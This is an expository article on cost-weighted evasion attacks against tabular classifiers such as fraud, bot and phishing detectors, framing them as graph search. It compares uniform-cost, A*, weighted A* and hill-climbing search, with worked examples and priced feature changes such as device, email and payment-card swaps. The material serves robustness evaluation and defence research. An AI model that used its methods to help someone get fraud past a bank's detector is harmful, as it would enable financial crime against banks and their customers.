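# Cost-weighted evasion attacks as graph search: greedy, beam and best-first strategies compared

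## What is a cost-weighted evasion attack?

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a trained classifier assign the wrong class by altering only its input. For example, spammers reword a message until it passes the filter, and fraudsters switch to another payment card when the bank's detector flags the first one. Such changes rarely cost the same. A new email address is nearly free and a stolen card may cost twenty dollars, so two sets of changes that evade the same detector can differ a hundredfold in price. In a cost-weighted evasion attack, the attacker looks for a set of changes that evades the classifier at low cost, or at least within budget. Each extra feature multiplies the number of possible combinations, so researchers treat the problem as a search over a graph whose nodes are modified inputs.

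### The classifier and the attacker

A bank's fraud detector, for example, takes a row of features describing a transaction and returns a score between 0 and 1, roughly how likely the transaction is to be fraudulent. The bank blocks any transaction that scores above a threshold, commonly 0.5. Some features are numeric, like the amount. Others are categorical, like the type of device, with a fixed list of values and no natural distance between them. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives a toy case with just these two features, in which a fraudster edits a fraudulent $200 payment from an Android phone until the detector no longer flags it.

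The input's original class is the source class (here, fraud), and the class the attacker wants is the target class (legitimate). The target confidence p(x), the classifier's score for the target class, measures the attacker's progress. If the detector's score f(x) measures fraud, then p(x) = 1 − f(x). A modified input x′ evades the classifier when p(x′) exceeds a threshold θ. The attacker can also set θ above the classifier's own threshold, so that the input passes with a margin. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) attacked a Twitter bot detector with θ = 0.5 and again with θ = 0.75, which required the disguised bot to get a higher score for the human class.

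Only some modified inputs are feasible. A payment must be positive, a card cannot be half Visa and half Mastercard, and a borrower cannot edit a credit bureau's records. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rules matter on a set of consumer loans. They first ran a standard gradient attack on a neural network and discarded the invalid records afterwards, which left an average of 3.7 valid evasions. They then enforced the loan-payment formula at every step and let the attack change only the fields that a borrower controls. With the same limit on the size of the change, this produced an average of 2,832.3 valid evasions, so an evaluator who filtered only at the end would have wrongly judged the model nearly safe.

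Work on images usually also requires that the modified input still truly belong to its original class. Kireev and colleagues reasonably drop this condition for tabular data, because an altered transaction that is feasible, that the attacker can afford and that gets past the detector is a problem for the bank whichever class it now resembles.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the model, including its parameters, and can use them to compute how far an input lies from the decision boundary. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the scores. In a decision-based attack, a more restrictive black-box variant, the attacker sees only the assigned class, so a change that brings the input closer to evasion without achieving it looks the same as a useless one. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi,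 Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on attacks against tabular models and counted 61 distinct attacks, of which 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 in between.

The person who measures a classifier's weakness may know more than the attacker does. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assumes a phisher who sees neither parameters nor scores, but it computes the exact minimum cost of evasion by searching the possible changes in order of cost. This minimum is a lower bound for any phisher limited to the same changes. A phisher with few queries may incur a higher cost or never find a successful evasion.

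### Why a distance is a poor measure of effort

In image research, the attacker must normally keep the modified input x′ within a distance ε of the original x, written ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The subscript p sets the norm used to measure that distance. L1 adds up the absolute changes in all features, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, L∞ is the largest change in any feature, and L0 is the number of features changed. This makes sense for images because all pixels represent the same kind of thing and people generally won't notice a change with a small norm.

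The analogy fails for tabular data. Kireev and colleagues ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether swapping an Android phone for an iPhone is. Neither question has a good answer. It is also unclear why a bank should care about perceptibility, since a fraudster gains more by getting away with an obvious jump to $2,000. For categorical features, distance is also a poor measure of how much a change matters. Software usually stores these features as one 0/1 column per category, so any switch flips exactly two columns and has an L1 length of 2, whether it is to a new browser or a new identity. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed, which is an L0 change of only 1 but describes a completely different applicant.

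Rescaling helps only in part. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks for tabular data, measures effort by the number of changed features and by the largest change after standardisation (L∞), which makes features with very different ranges comparable. But a feature's spread in the population may have little to do with how hard it is for an attacker to change. L∞ also doesn't add up changes across features, so changing thirty features by 0.1 each counts as the same effort as changing one by 0.1.

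A cost function replaces the distance with whatever the attacker actually pays. Kireev and colleagues write it c(x, x′), the adversarial cost of turning x into x′, and require only that it is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. Most of the practical work adds one assumption, that the cost is modular, meaning that it is the sum of separate costs for each changed feature:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

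Each cᵢ can be any table or formula. Kireev and colleagues assumed the following prices, among others, for three public data sets.

| Data set | Change | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| IEEECIS (card payments) | Device type | $0.10 |
| | Email domain | $0.20 |
| | Type of payment card | $20 |
| TwitterBot (bot accounts) | One like or retweet | $0.025 |
| | One tweet or reply | $2 |
| HomeCredit (loan applications) | Weekday or hour of application | $0.10 |
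| | Registered phone | $10 |
| | Car ownership | $100 |
| | Education level | $1,000 |

Changing the device and changing the card are each one edit, and the second costs 200 times as much. Prices can also depend on direction. Kulynych and colleagues let their bot owner buy extra tweets but not delete old ones, and in the phishing study every reverse change has an infinite price. Nor does the price have to grow in a straight line. For loan applicants who pay a stranger with excellent credit to share an account, Kireev and colleagues suppose that each such deal moves a credit score x, on a scale from 0 to 1, halfway to the maximum and costs $10,000. Going from x to x′ then costs

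$10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

so that the climb from 0.9 to 0.95 is as expensive as the one from 0.5 to 0.75. No norm on the raw score behaves like that.

These prices are rough. Some come from darknet markets and commercial services, and several of the loan figures are only illustrative. Rough prices can still be useful to a defender, who needs only a lower bound, because a system that withstands an attacker at the estimated prices also withstands one who has to pay more.

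### Three things an attacker might want

The oldest objective is the cheapest evasion. Among all feasible x′, the attacker solves

minimise c(x, x′) subject to p(x′) > θ

and the value at the solution is the minimal adversarial cost. Kulynych and colleagues use it as a measure of security, since it is the least that anyone must spend to get this particular input past this particular classifier.

Many attackers do not need the minimum. Someone with a budget ε is content with any feasible x′ for which

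p(x′) > θ and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

The third objective brings in the reward. Let g(x′) be the gain from a successful attack, for instance the amount of the fraudulent payment. The attacker's utility is gain minus cost, and the attack is worth launching if utility reaches some margin τ:

p(x′) > θ and g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

This looks like a new problem, but if the edits leave the gain as it was, so that g(x′) = g(x), the last condition rearranges to

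c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ = ε(x)

which is the budget objective again with a separate budget for each input. Take an attacker who merely wants to break even, τ = 0. A $200 payment justifies a $20 card. A $15 payment does not, and the fraudster has to make do with the device and the email address. If the gain is smaller than the margin, the budget is negative and there is nothing to look for.

So one search procedure can serve both of the looser objectives. Finding the minimum-cost evasion also resolves both, because an evasion within the budget exists exactly when the minimal adversarial cost is within the budget. But an attacker who stops at the first evasion within the budget learns only an upper bound on the minimal cost.

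The assumption of constant gain may not hold in fraud, where the payment amount is a feature that the attacker could edit. Kireev and colleagues allowed this, at a price of one dollar for each dollar added, and found no substantial difference on undefended models. This is a fairly weak test, though, because at that price a larger payment adds as much to the cost as to the gain. It can help the attacker only by shifting the classifier's score.

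### From spam filters to images and back

Assigning a cost to each change predates the modern literature on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who pays a separate cost for each altered feature. The classifier was naive Bayes, which adds a term for each feature to get the log odds of spam, and the filter blocks a message if this total is too high. The spammer must therefore find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues wrote this as an integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each possible change. The problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case, but rounding the log odds to a grid makes it solvable by dynamic programming to any desired precision. The spammer then sends the altered message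 only if evading the filter is worth more than the changes cost, which is the third objective with the first as a subproblem.

In one experiment, a message that got through was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word cost 1. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an unprepared naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages as originally written and all 481 after the spammer added words.

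That spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one example of each kind of message and can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They defined minimal adversarial cost and asked when an attacker can reach it, or come within a constant factor of it, with a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem. For linear classifiers with continuous features, attackers can get as close to the minimum as they like by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. With yes-or-no features, finding out which features matter is NP-complete in general, but Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can still get within a factor of two of the minimum when every change costs the same.

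In practice, the attacks did better than the proven guarantee. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, more than half of the disguises had a cost at most 17% above the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never got started, which made up 16.3% of runs for one filter and 27.6% for the other. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 for an attacker with a 1,000-word dictionary to 261,000 for one with 23,000 words.

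In 2013, researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network. According to Kireev and colleagues, the cost-based view declined from then on, as researchers largely stopped looking for the lowest-cost evasion and bounded the norm of the change instead. Image methods carried over to tabular data, where 13 of the 19 gradient-based attacks reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues adapt an image attack. In 2018, Kulynych and colleagues argued for a return to costs for bots, malware and other inputs that do not vary smoothly, and Kireev and colleagues extended the argument to financial tables.

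Recent work has only partly returned to cost-weighted attacks. The attacks in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) still use perturbation size rather than cost. In *FraudBench* (August 2026), Zeng and colleagues use an L∞ limit of 0.1 on rescaled features, but they call this a stress test and ask for monetary budgets in future work.

### What the experiments measure

Success rate is the share of correctly classified test inputs for which the attack finds an evasion that meets the objective. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong do not count, since otherwise a bad classifier would make the attack look stronger. The second measure is the average cost of the successful attacks. This average leaves out failures, so it can mislead badly without the success rate next to it. Kulynych and colleagues measured the cost of disguising Twitter bots in dollars. At a target confidence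 of 50%, an evasion existed for 70% of the bots, at an average of $35.70 and a maximum of $281.60. At 75%, the average rose to $57.60, but the maximum fell to $218.20 because the most expensive bot to disguise no longer had an evasion. Only 19% of the bots had one at that level.

The remaining measures describe search effort. Expanding a node means generating every input that is one allowed change away from the modified input it represents, and the number of expansions shows how much of the graph a search explored. A model query is one request for the classifier's score, and a single expansion can take many queries, up to one for each new input. Runtime depends on both counts and on the code. Kulynych and colleagues found that the search that expanded fewer nodes sometimes took longer, which they attributed to their Python implementation.

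Adversarial cost, as defined above, covers the final disguised input but not the search for it. This omission matters if the attacker has to probe a live system, where rate limits and monitoring restrict queries. Some queries are also worse for the attacker than others. In content moderation, for example, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that a submission that lands in the wrong class can trigger a review or a penalty. The paper's attacks favour the less risky kind of query, and in some settings they improve on earlier methods by up to 40%.

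## How does choosing feature changes become a graph search?

A fraudster who can change the email address, the device and the card has only seven combinations of changes and could try them all. The loan applicants in Kireev and colleagues' paper can alter 28 features. Even if each feature had just one alternative value, there would be 2²⁸ versions of the application, or about 268 million, which is too many to try. Graph search avoids listing them all by building combinations one change at a time and concentrating on extending those that look most promising.

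### The transformation graph

The transformation graph represents everything an attacker could do to one input. Each node is a feasible input. An edge runs from node v to node t if a single allowed change turns v into t, and it has a cost ω(v, t) > 0. A series of changes is a path, and its path cost is the sum of its edge costs:

W(x → v₁ → … → vₙ) = ω(x, v₁) + ω(v₁, v₂) + … + ω(vₙ₋₁, vₙ)

A node v passes the goal test if it evades the classifier, meaning p(v) > θ. The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the lowest-cost path from the original input x to any node that passes this test. The search uses the classifier only to test or rank nodes, not to build the graph, so the same graph works against a logistic regression and a neural network.

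According to the *Guide* for trickster, the library containing the attack code of Kulynych and colleagues, a user writes three short functions instead of building the graph in advance. The first takes an input and returns its neighbours with their costs, the second tests whether an input meets the goal, and the third computes a hash, a short fingerprint used to identify inputs the search has already visited. The guide's toy detector flags an account as a bot if it has fewer likes than tweets, and the attacker starts with 15 tweets and 5 likes. Adding a like costs 10, while removing a like or adding or removing a tweet costs 1. The lowest-cost evasion is to delete ten tweets, for a total cost of 10.

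The graph represents feasibility by leaving out edges for changes the attacker cannot make. Without the edges that delete tweets, the same attacker would need ten more likes and the cost would rise to 100. When Kulynych and colleagues disguised web traffic to hide which site a person was visiting from an eavesdropper, they included edges that add a dummy packet but none that remove a packet, because removal would damage the page. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* codes each website feature as −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate) and assigns infinite cost to reverse changes, which is equivalent to leaving out every edge that lowers a value.

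Each edge missing from the graph reflects an assumption that the attacker cannot make that change. If the assumption is wrong, the classifier looks safer than it is. Real phishers might also plant misleading signs of legitimacy or exploit quirks in the software that extracts the features. According to the phishing study, either would enlarge the set of possible changes, so the true minimum cost could be lower.

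When features depend on one another, an edge that changes only one of them can lead to an impossible record. For example, a loan's monthly payment follows from its amount, interest rate and term, so the amount cannot change alone. One remedy is an edge that changes the amount and the payment together. The two main papers mostly avoid the problem. Kireev and colleagues avoided interdependent features, and Kulynych and colleagues dropped three features, including the ratio of followers to friends, because they could not compute the effect of a change without the original tweets.

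The papers also differ in how much one edge can change a feature. For numeric features, Kulynych and colleagues allow a move to the next value up or down. Kireev and colleagues connect any two inputs that differ in one feature, however large the difference. In their talk at the NDSS security conference, a payment with an epfl.ch email address is one edge away from the same payment with a gmail.com, icloud.com or mail.ru address, and these changes cost between $0.02 and $6. Small steps give each node few neighbours but make paths long. A search that looks only one edge ahead may also choose badly if a feature has to move several steps before the classifier's score improves.

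Splitting a change into small steps can capture costs that the distance between two inputs does not. Kulynych and colleagues divided each numeric feature into ranges, called buckets, and gave each bucket its own 0/1 column. The L1 distance from the third bucket to the sixth is therefore 2, the same as from the third to the fourth. On the graph, the move to the sixth bucket takes three edges of cost 2 each, for a total path cost of 6. For one bot in their test set, two edges raised the target confidence from 0.12 to 0.54. One edge removed an app from the list of apps used for posting, and the other moved the number of favourites up one bucket.

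Large jumps create a different problem, because a path can change the same feature twice and add both costs. If a fraudster switches from epfl.ch to gmail.com and then to icloud.com, the path cost includes both edges, whereas the modular cost compares only the original address with the final one. The cheapest path has the same cost as the modular measure as long as no detour through a third value costs less than the direct change. Kireev and colleagues check the budget against the direct cost c(x, t), so a change that is later replaced adds nothing to the cost in their algorithm.

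### Putting continuous features on a grid

A continuous feature has too many values for each to have its own node, so the search considers only a finite set of them. Kulynych and colleagues used 20 buckets per feature, with roughly equal numbers of training accounts in each. They also trained the classifier on the buckets, so all values within a bucket get the same score and the search cannot miss an evasion by ignoring exact values. Only the cost is approximate, because they calculated it from the previous value to the lowest value in the new bucket, which makes the path cost a lower bound on the attacker's actual cost.

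A grid can miss evasions when the classifier uses the exact value. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant once the stated income reaches $43,200. The applicant earns $40,000, and each extra dollar of income costs $1 to fake, as Kireev and colleagues assume. The cheapest evasion costs $3,200. On a grid with steps of $5,000, the first income that works is $45,000, so the search returns an evasion that costs $5,000. With a budget of $4,000, the search finds nothing, and the model wrongly looks safe. Decision trees can cause a worse error, since a tree may approve only a narrow band of values between two grid points.

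A finer grid reduces this risk but makes the search slower. If one edge can change a feature to any value on the grid, ten times as many grid points give each expanded node about ten times as many neighbours for that feature.

### A three-feature example

The following invented example is small enough to check by hand. A fraudulent payment needs 10 points to get past a detector. Changing the email address gives 4 points and costs $2, changing the device gives 6 points and costs $5, and changing the card gives 10 points and costs $6. The target confidence is

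p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points − 10) / 4))

which is exactly 0.5 at 10 points, and here 0.5 counts as an evasion.

| Changes | Points | Target confidence | Cost | Evades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.08 | $0 | No |
| Email | 4 | 0.18 | $2 | No |
| Device | 6 | 0.27 | $5 | No |
| Card | 10 | 0.50 | $6 | Yes |
| Email and device | 10 | 0.50 | $7 | Yes |
| Email and card | 14 | 0.73 | $8 | Yes |
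| Device and card | 16 | 0.82 | $11 | Yes |
| All three | 20 | 0.92 | $13 | Yes |

The minimal adversarial cost is $6, for changing only the card. The graph has eight nodes, one for each row. Edges lead from each node to those that add one more change, so the original payment has three neighbours and the node with all three changes has none.

### Best-first search, step by step

Best-first search keeps a queue of waiting nodes and repeatedly expands the one with the best score, which by convention is the lowest. The version that Kireev and colleagues use also has a budget ε and a beam size B, the maximum number of nodes in the queue.

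1. Put the original input x in the queue and start an empty set of visited nodes.
2. If the queue is empty, stop without a solution. Otherwise, remove the node with the lowest score and call it v.
3. If v is already in the visited set, discard it and return to step 2. If not, add it to the set.
4. Apply the goal test to v. If v evades the classifier, return it and stop.
5. Expand v by generating every input one edge away.
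6. Discard any new input t that is in the visited set or costs more than the budget, c(x, t) > ε. Score the rest and add them to the queue.
7. If the queue now holds more than B nodes, drop the ones with the worst scores. Return to step 2.

In the example, suppose the budget is $10, the queue is unlimited and the score is cost. The search expands the original payment and adds email ($2), device ($5) and card ($6) to the queue. It then removes email, which fails the goal test, and adds email plus device ($7) and email plus card ($8). Device comes next and also fails. One of its neighbours, device plus card, costs $11, so the search discards it. Card is now the cheapest node in the queue. It passes the test, and the search returns it at $6 without generating the payment with all three changes.

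The search can safely discard nodes that exceed the budget. Costs are modular and positive, so the attacker can reach any set of changes within the budget through smaller, lower-cost sets, provided that these intermediate inputs are also feasible. If the graph is finite and the queue is unlimited, an empty queue therefore proves that the graph contains no evasion within the budget. This conclusion doesn't follow if the queue has a size limit, because the search may have dropped a node that led to an evasion.

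A search that tests each node as soon as it generates it, instead of waiting until step 4, may miss the cheapest evasion. Helmert (2025), in *B12. State-Space Search*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Basel, lists this early testing among the common bugs that lose optimality and can go unnoticed for a long time. If the card in the example cost $8, a search that tested early would find it during the first expansion and return it, while a search that waited would first find the $7 option of removing email and device. Early testing does no harm to an attacker who wants any evasion within the budget, and it saves work.

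A search may find a lower-cost path to a node it has already visited. This does not happen in uniform-cost search, which always expands the lowest-cost node found so far and has therefore already found the lowest-cost path to any node it expands. Other scoring rules do not guarantee this. Helmert (2024), in *B11. State-Space Search*, describes the usual remedy, called reopening, in which the search expands the node again at its new, lower cost. The pseudocode of Kulynych and colleagues similarly returns a visited node to the queue if its score improves. The pseudocode of Kireev and colleagues does not, but reopening matters less there because the modular cost of a node depends only on which features differ from the original, not on the order in which they changed.

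### One algorithm under several names

Many well-known search algorithms differ only in the score they use and the number of nodes they keep. In the table, W(t) is the cost of the path the search took to node t, and h(t) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost from t to an evasion.

| Algorithm | Score (lowest first) | Queue size |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | W(t) | Unlimited |
| Greedy best-first search | h(t) | Unlimited |
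| A* | W(t) + h(t) | Unlimited |
| Weighted A* | W(t) + w · h(t), with w > 1 | Unlimited |
| Hill climbing | Any, often h(t) | 1 |
| Beam search | Any | B, more than 1 but limited |

Uniform-cost search scores a state t only by the cost of reaching it, and greedy best-first search only by the estimated cost remaining. A* adds the two, so its score estimates the total cost of an evasion that goes through t. Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a weight w. Helmert points out that w = 0 gives uniform-cost search, w = 1 gives A*, and a very large w behaves like greedy best-first search. To guarantee that A* finds the lowest-cost evasion, the heuristic must be admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost.

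The word "greedy" can refer to different kinds of search. Greedy best-first search keeps every node it has yet to expand and can return to an earlier one if its first choice leads nowhere. Hill climbing cannot go back, because it commits to the best child of the current node (University of Toronto lecture slides, 2016). Like hill climbing, Universal Greedy, the attack that Kireev and colleagues propose, has a beam size of one. Its scoring rule is the gain in target confidence per unit of cost.

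The A* scores printed in both main papers include only the cost of the last edge, while textbook versions include the cost of the whole path to the node. Kulynych and colleagues give the score as ω(v, t) + h(t), where v is the node the search has just expanded and t is its new neighbour. Kireev and colleagues write c(v, t) + λ · h(t), where λ is a weight like w. Both papers also count only the last edge in uniform-cost search. Slides from the University of Washington, for instance, give the textbook version of that score, which is the sum of edge costs from the start to the node.

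This difference changes the result in the three-feature example. If uniform-cost search scores each node by its last edge, it expands email first, with a score of 2. The node with both email and device then enters the queue with a score of 5, the price of the device alone, ahead of the card at 6. The search therefore returns email and device for $7 instead of the card for $6.

The problem is probably in the notation rather than the experiments, because Kulynych and colleagues define the attacker's task by the full path cost, and both papers describe uniform-cost search as optimal. But a search programmed from the printed formula will lose the guarantee of optimality, which depends on the full path cost.

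### How large is the graph?

Kulynych and colleagues use a toy bot detector to show why uniform-cost search can be infeasible. The detector has two features, the account's age and number of replies. Each step raises or lowers one feature by one, so a node has up to four neighbours. They allow at most 30 steps up or down in either feature and bound the number of nodes by 4³⁰, or 2⁶⁰. Expanding that many nodes at one nanosecond each would take 36 years.

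This figure counts sequences of steps, not distinct inputs. Raising the age and then the replies produces the same account as raising the replies first, and a search that records visited nodes expands that account only once. A feature that can move 30 steps either way has 61 possible values, so two such features give 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct accounts. At the same speed, the search would finish in under four microseconds. In the three-feature example, all six orders of making the three changes result in the same payment.

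The search space still grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with 61 values each give 61¹⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁷, distinct inputs. A full search would take about 23 years even with a complete record of visited nodes, and storing that record would also be a problem.

Some graphs are infinite. In the web-traffic application, a node is a sequence of packets, and an edge inserts one dummy packet, incoming or outgoing, between two adjacent packets, so an attacker can always add another. A sequence of 1,750 packets, the average length in the experiment, has 1,749 gaps and therefore 3,498 neighbours, each of which has 3,500 neighbours of its own. Kulynych and colleagues used hill climbing here and limited each search to 5,000 iterations.

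In such cases, graph search is practical only because it generates nodes as needed. The graph's total size matters much more for a search that must rule out every lower-cost alternative than for one that follows a good scoring rule to an evasion a few edges away.

### Earlier attacks as instances of the same search

Researchers had been running such searches for years, usually without calling them graph searches. Kulynych and colleagues restated eight earlier attacks in terms of a transformation graph, a scoring rule and a queue size.

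| Domain | Allowed changes | Cost | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (five attacks) | Replace, insert or delete characters, words or phrases | Number of substitutions in one, change in meaning in another, none stated in three | Hill climbing in three, beam search in one, best-first in one |
| Malware | Flip 0/1 features | A norm | Hill climbing |
| App recommendations | Add or modify items | A norm | Hill climbing |
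| Credit scoring | Switch categories | Number of modifications | Uniform-cost search |

Five of the eight attacks use hill climbing, and none assigns a monetary cost to changes. Six rank changes by the model's gradient, which requires white-box access. One of the text attacks uses only the classifier's confidence, so it works with black-box access. The credit-scoring attack searches exhaustively, trying smaller sets of changes first, and is the only one that guarantees a minimum-cost solution.

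Some attacks do not fit this scheme. The integer program that Dalvi and colleagues used to disguise spam solves for all changes at once instead of moving from node to node. Kulynych and colleagues also exclude evolutionary attacks, which keep a population of candidates and can combine two of them into a new one, whereas an edge in the graph starts from a single input. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues includes an example from credit scoring, a genetic algorithm that pursues four objectives at once, including misclassification, a small change and respect for the domain's constraints.

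Standard software for attacking text models now separates the graph from the search method. TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models, treats choosing changes as a combinatorial optimisation problem. According to its *Search Methods API Reference*, this problem is typically solved with heuristic search algorithms, and each search method is a separate component built on a common template.

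## When can a search prove it has found the cheapest evasion?

A search can prove it has found the cheapest evasion in the graph by showing that no lower-cost input evades the classifier. Uniform-cost search does this by testing every lower-cost input. A* can do it with fewer tests because it uses a lower bound on the remaining cost to rule out inputs that cannot lead to a cheaper evasion.

### Uniform-cost search

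Uniform-cost search removes nodes from the queue in order of path cost. When it removes the first evasion, it has already removed every node with a lower path cost, and none of them was an evasion. All edge costs are positive, so extending a path from any node still in the queue can only increase its cost. The first evasion therefore has the minimal adversarial cost. This proof requires no assumptions about the classifier, so the guarantee holds for any type of model and with black-box access.

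However, the search has to expand every node cheaper than the solution. In the Twitter-bot study by Kulynych and colleagues, accounts have 11 numeric features, each of which can move one bucket up or down, and six posting apps that the attacker can add or remove. An account thus has up to 28 neighbours. Up to 389 accounts are two changes away, and up to 3,584 are three changes away. Proving that an evasion with four changes is minimal can therefore take about 4,000 expansions, and proving it for seven changes can take about 792,000.

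### How A* avoids part of the work

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced A* with the example of a road map. A search for the shortest route to a city can use the straight-line distance to that city as its heuristic, since no road is shorter. A town in the wrong direction then gets a poor score even if the road to it is short.

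Their proof that A* finds the lowest-cost path carries over to evasion. Let m be the minimal adversarial cost, and suppose A* is about to return an evasion that costs more than m. Somewhere on the cheapest path to an evasion there is a node v that is still waiting in the queue and that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. The heuristic never overestimates, so

W(v) + h(v) ≤ m

The evasion that A* is about to return has no remaining cost, so its score equals its cost, which is more than m. But v has a lower score, so A* would have removed v first, which is a contradiction.

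A* saves more work when its heuristic is closer to the true remaining cost. Pohl (1970), in *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph*, calculated this for an infinite binary tree in which every edge counts as one step. If the goal is k steps away and the heuristic is never wrong by more than e steps, A* expands 2ᵉ · k + 1 nodes in the worst case. For a goal ten steps away, that means 11 expansions with a perfect heuristic and 81 with errors of up to three steps.

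A slightly stronger property than admissibility is consistency. A heuristic is consistent if it never falls by more than the cost of the edge just taken:

h(v) ≤ ω(v, t) + h(t)

Hart and colleagues proved that A* with a consistent heuristic never has to reopen a node. They also proved that any other algorithm that has the same information and guarantees a lowest-cost solution must expand every node that A* expands, apart from ties, because a skipped node could lead to a lower-cost solution. Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, showed that if the heuristic is admissible but not consistent, A* can expand more nodes than another algorithm with the same guarantee, and no algorithm is best on every problem.

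These theorems concern the number of expansions, not running time. Hart and colleagues pointed out that computing a heuristic may take longer than the expansions it saves, in which case a cruder lower bound is better.

### The distance to the decision boundary

For attacks on classifiers, Kulynych and colleagues found a counterpart to straight-line distance on a road map. An attacker who could move freely through continuous space, for example by setting a 0/1 column to 0.3, would have all the real attacker's options and more. The distance r(v) from an input v to the nearest evading point in continuous space is therefore a lower bound on the real attacker's cost of evading from v.

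The construction requires the cost of each edge to be the distance between its two ends under some norm, ω(v, t) = ‖v − t‖. The heuristic h(v) is r(v) if v does not yet evade the classifier and 0 if it does. To see that it is admissible, take any path from v through v₁, …, vₙ to an evasion y. Then

r(v) ≤ ‖v − y‖ ≤ ‖v − v₁‖ + ‖v₁ − v₂‖ + … + ‖vₙ − y‖

The first inequality holds because r(v) is the distance from v to the nearest evading point, and y is an evading point. The second is the triangle inequality. The right-hand side is the path cost, so the heuristic never exceeds that cost. The same reasoning on a single edge gives r(v) ≤ ‖v − t‖ + r(t), so the exact distance is also a consistent heuristic.

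For linear models this distance has a simple formula. Logistic regression first computes a raw score s(x) = β · x + b, with one coefficient in β for each column, and then converts it to a target confidence p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x))). A target confidence of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 0, and the distance to that boundary is

r(x) = |s(x)| / ‖β‖*

where ‖β‖* is the dual norm of the coefficients, meaning the fastest rate at which the raw score can rise per unit of distance. If cost is an L1 distance, the attacker does best to put all effort into the column with the largest coefficient, so the dual norm is the size of that coefficient. For L2 it is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. For L∞, where moving every column costs no more than moving one, it is the sum of their absolute values. An attacker who wants a target confidence of 0.75 needs a raw score of ln 3, about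 1.10, so the numerator becomes 1.10 − s(x).

### A lower bound in dollars

Kulynych and colleagues suggested that a weighted norm could extend this to monetary costs, but they did not derive the extension. For classifiers whose score is a sum of points from separate features, such as logistic regression and naive Bayes, a short argument gives a lower bound.

Let ρ be the best rate of any allowed change, in points gained per dollar. A change that costs ω dollars adds at most ρ · ω points, so a series of changes that costs C dollars in total adds at most ρ · C. If an input v still lacks G(v) points, then C must be at least G(v) / ρ. The heuristic

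h(v) = G(v) / ρ

therefore never overestimates, and it is zero once the input has enough points. It is also consistent, because no edge can reduce the missing points by more than ρ times its cost. If each column i has a fixed price aᵢ per unit, ρ is the largest value of |βᵢ| / aᵢ, which is the dual of the weighted L1 norm. But the argument doesn't need a norm. Changes that the attacker cannot make simply drop out of the maximum, and the price of a change may depend on its direction.

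In the three-feature example, where a payment needs 10 points, the email address has the best rate, with 4 points for $2, or 2 points per dollar. After expanding the original payment, A* has these nodes in its queue:

| Node | Cost so far | Points missing | Heuristic | A* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | $2 | 6 | $3 | $5 |
| Card | $6 | 0 | $0 | $6 |
| Device | $5 | 4 | $2 | $7 |

A* expands email next, which adds email plus device at $7 and email plus card at $8. The card now has the lowest score, and A* returns it at $6 after two expansions. Uniform-cost search also expands the device, because $5 is less than $6. A* can skip it because the device plus the lowest possible cost of gaining four more points is $7, more than the card's $6.

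The bound becomes weak when one change is extremely cheap. If the email cost $0.02, the best rate would be 200 points per dollar and the heuristic for the original payment would be $0.05, although the cheapest evasion (email and device) costs $5.02. The bound is this low because it applies the email's rate to every missing point, even though the attacker can change the email only once. If each feature has only one alternative value, a tighter bound adds up the costs of the unused changes, starting with the most points per dollar, until they cover the missing points, and counts only the needed fraction of the last one. Here the email supplies 4 points for $0.02 and the other 6 points cost $3.60 at the card's rate of 10 points for $6, so the bound rises to $3.62. This refinement is probably necessary with real prices, which range from cents to hundreds of dollars.

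### Weighted A*: a guarantee within a factor

A* can spend a long time on candidates that are almost equally good. Dechter and Pearl gave this as a reason researchers had tried inadmissible heuristics. The usual compromise, which goes back to Pohl, is weighted A* with an admissible heuristic. According to *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011), the weight speeds up the search by making nodes close to a goal look more attractive, so the search goes deeper instead of broader.

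The evasion it returns costs at most w times the minimum. As before, some waiting node v lies on a cheapest path at its lowest cost, and

W(v) + w · h(v) ≤ w · (W(v) + h(v)) ≤ w · m

An evasion that costs more than w · m would have a higher score than v and could not come out first. A defender can also use the bound to calculate a minimum cost for evasion. If weighted A* with w = 5 finds an evasion for $50, no evasion in the graph costs less than $10.

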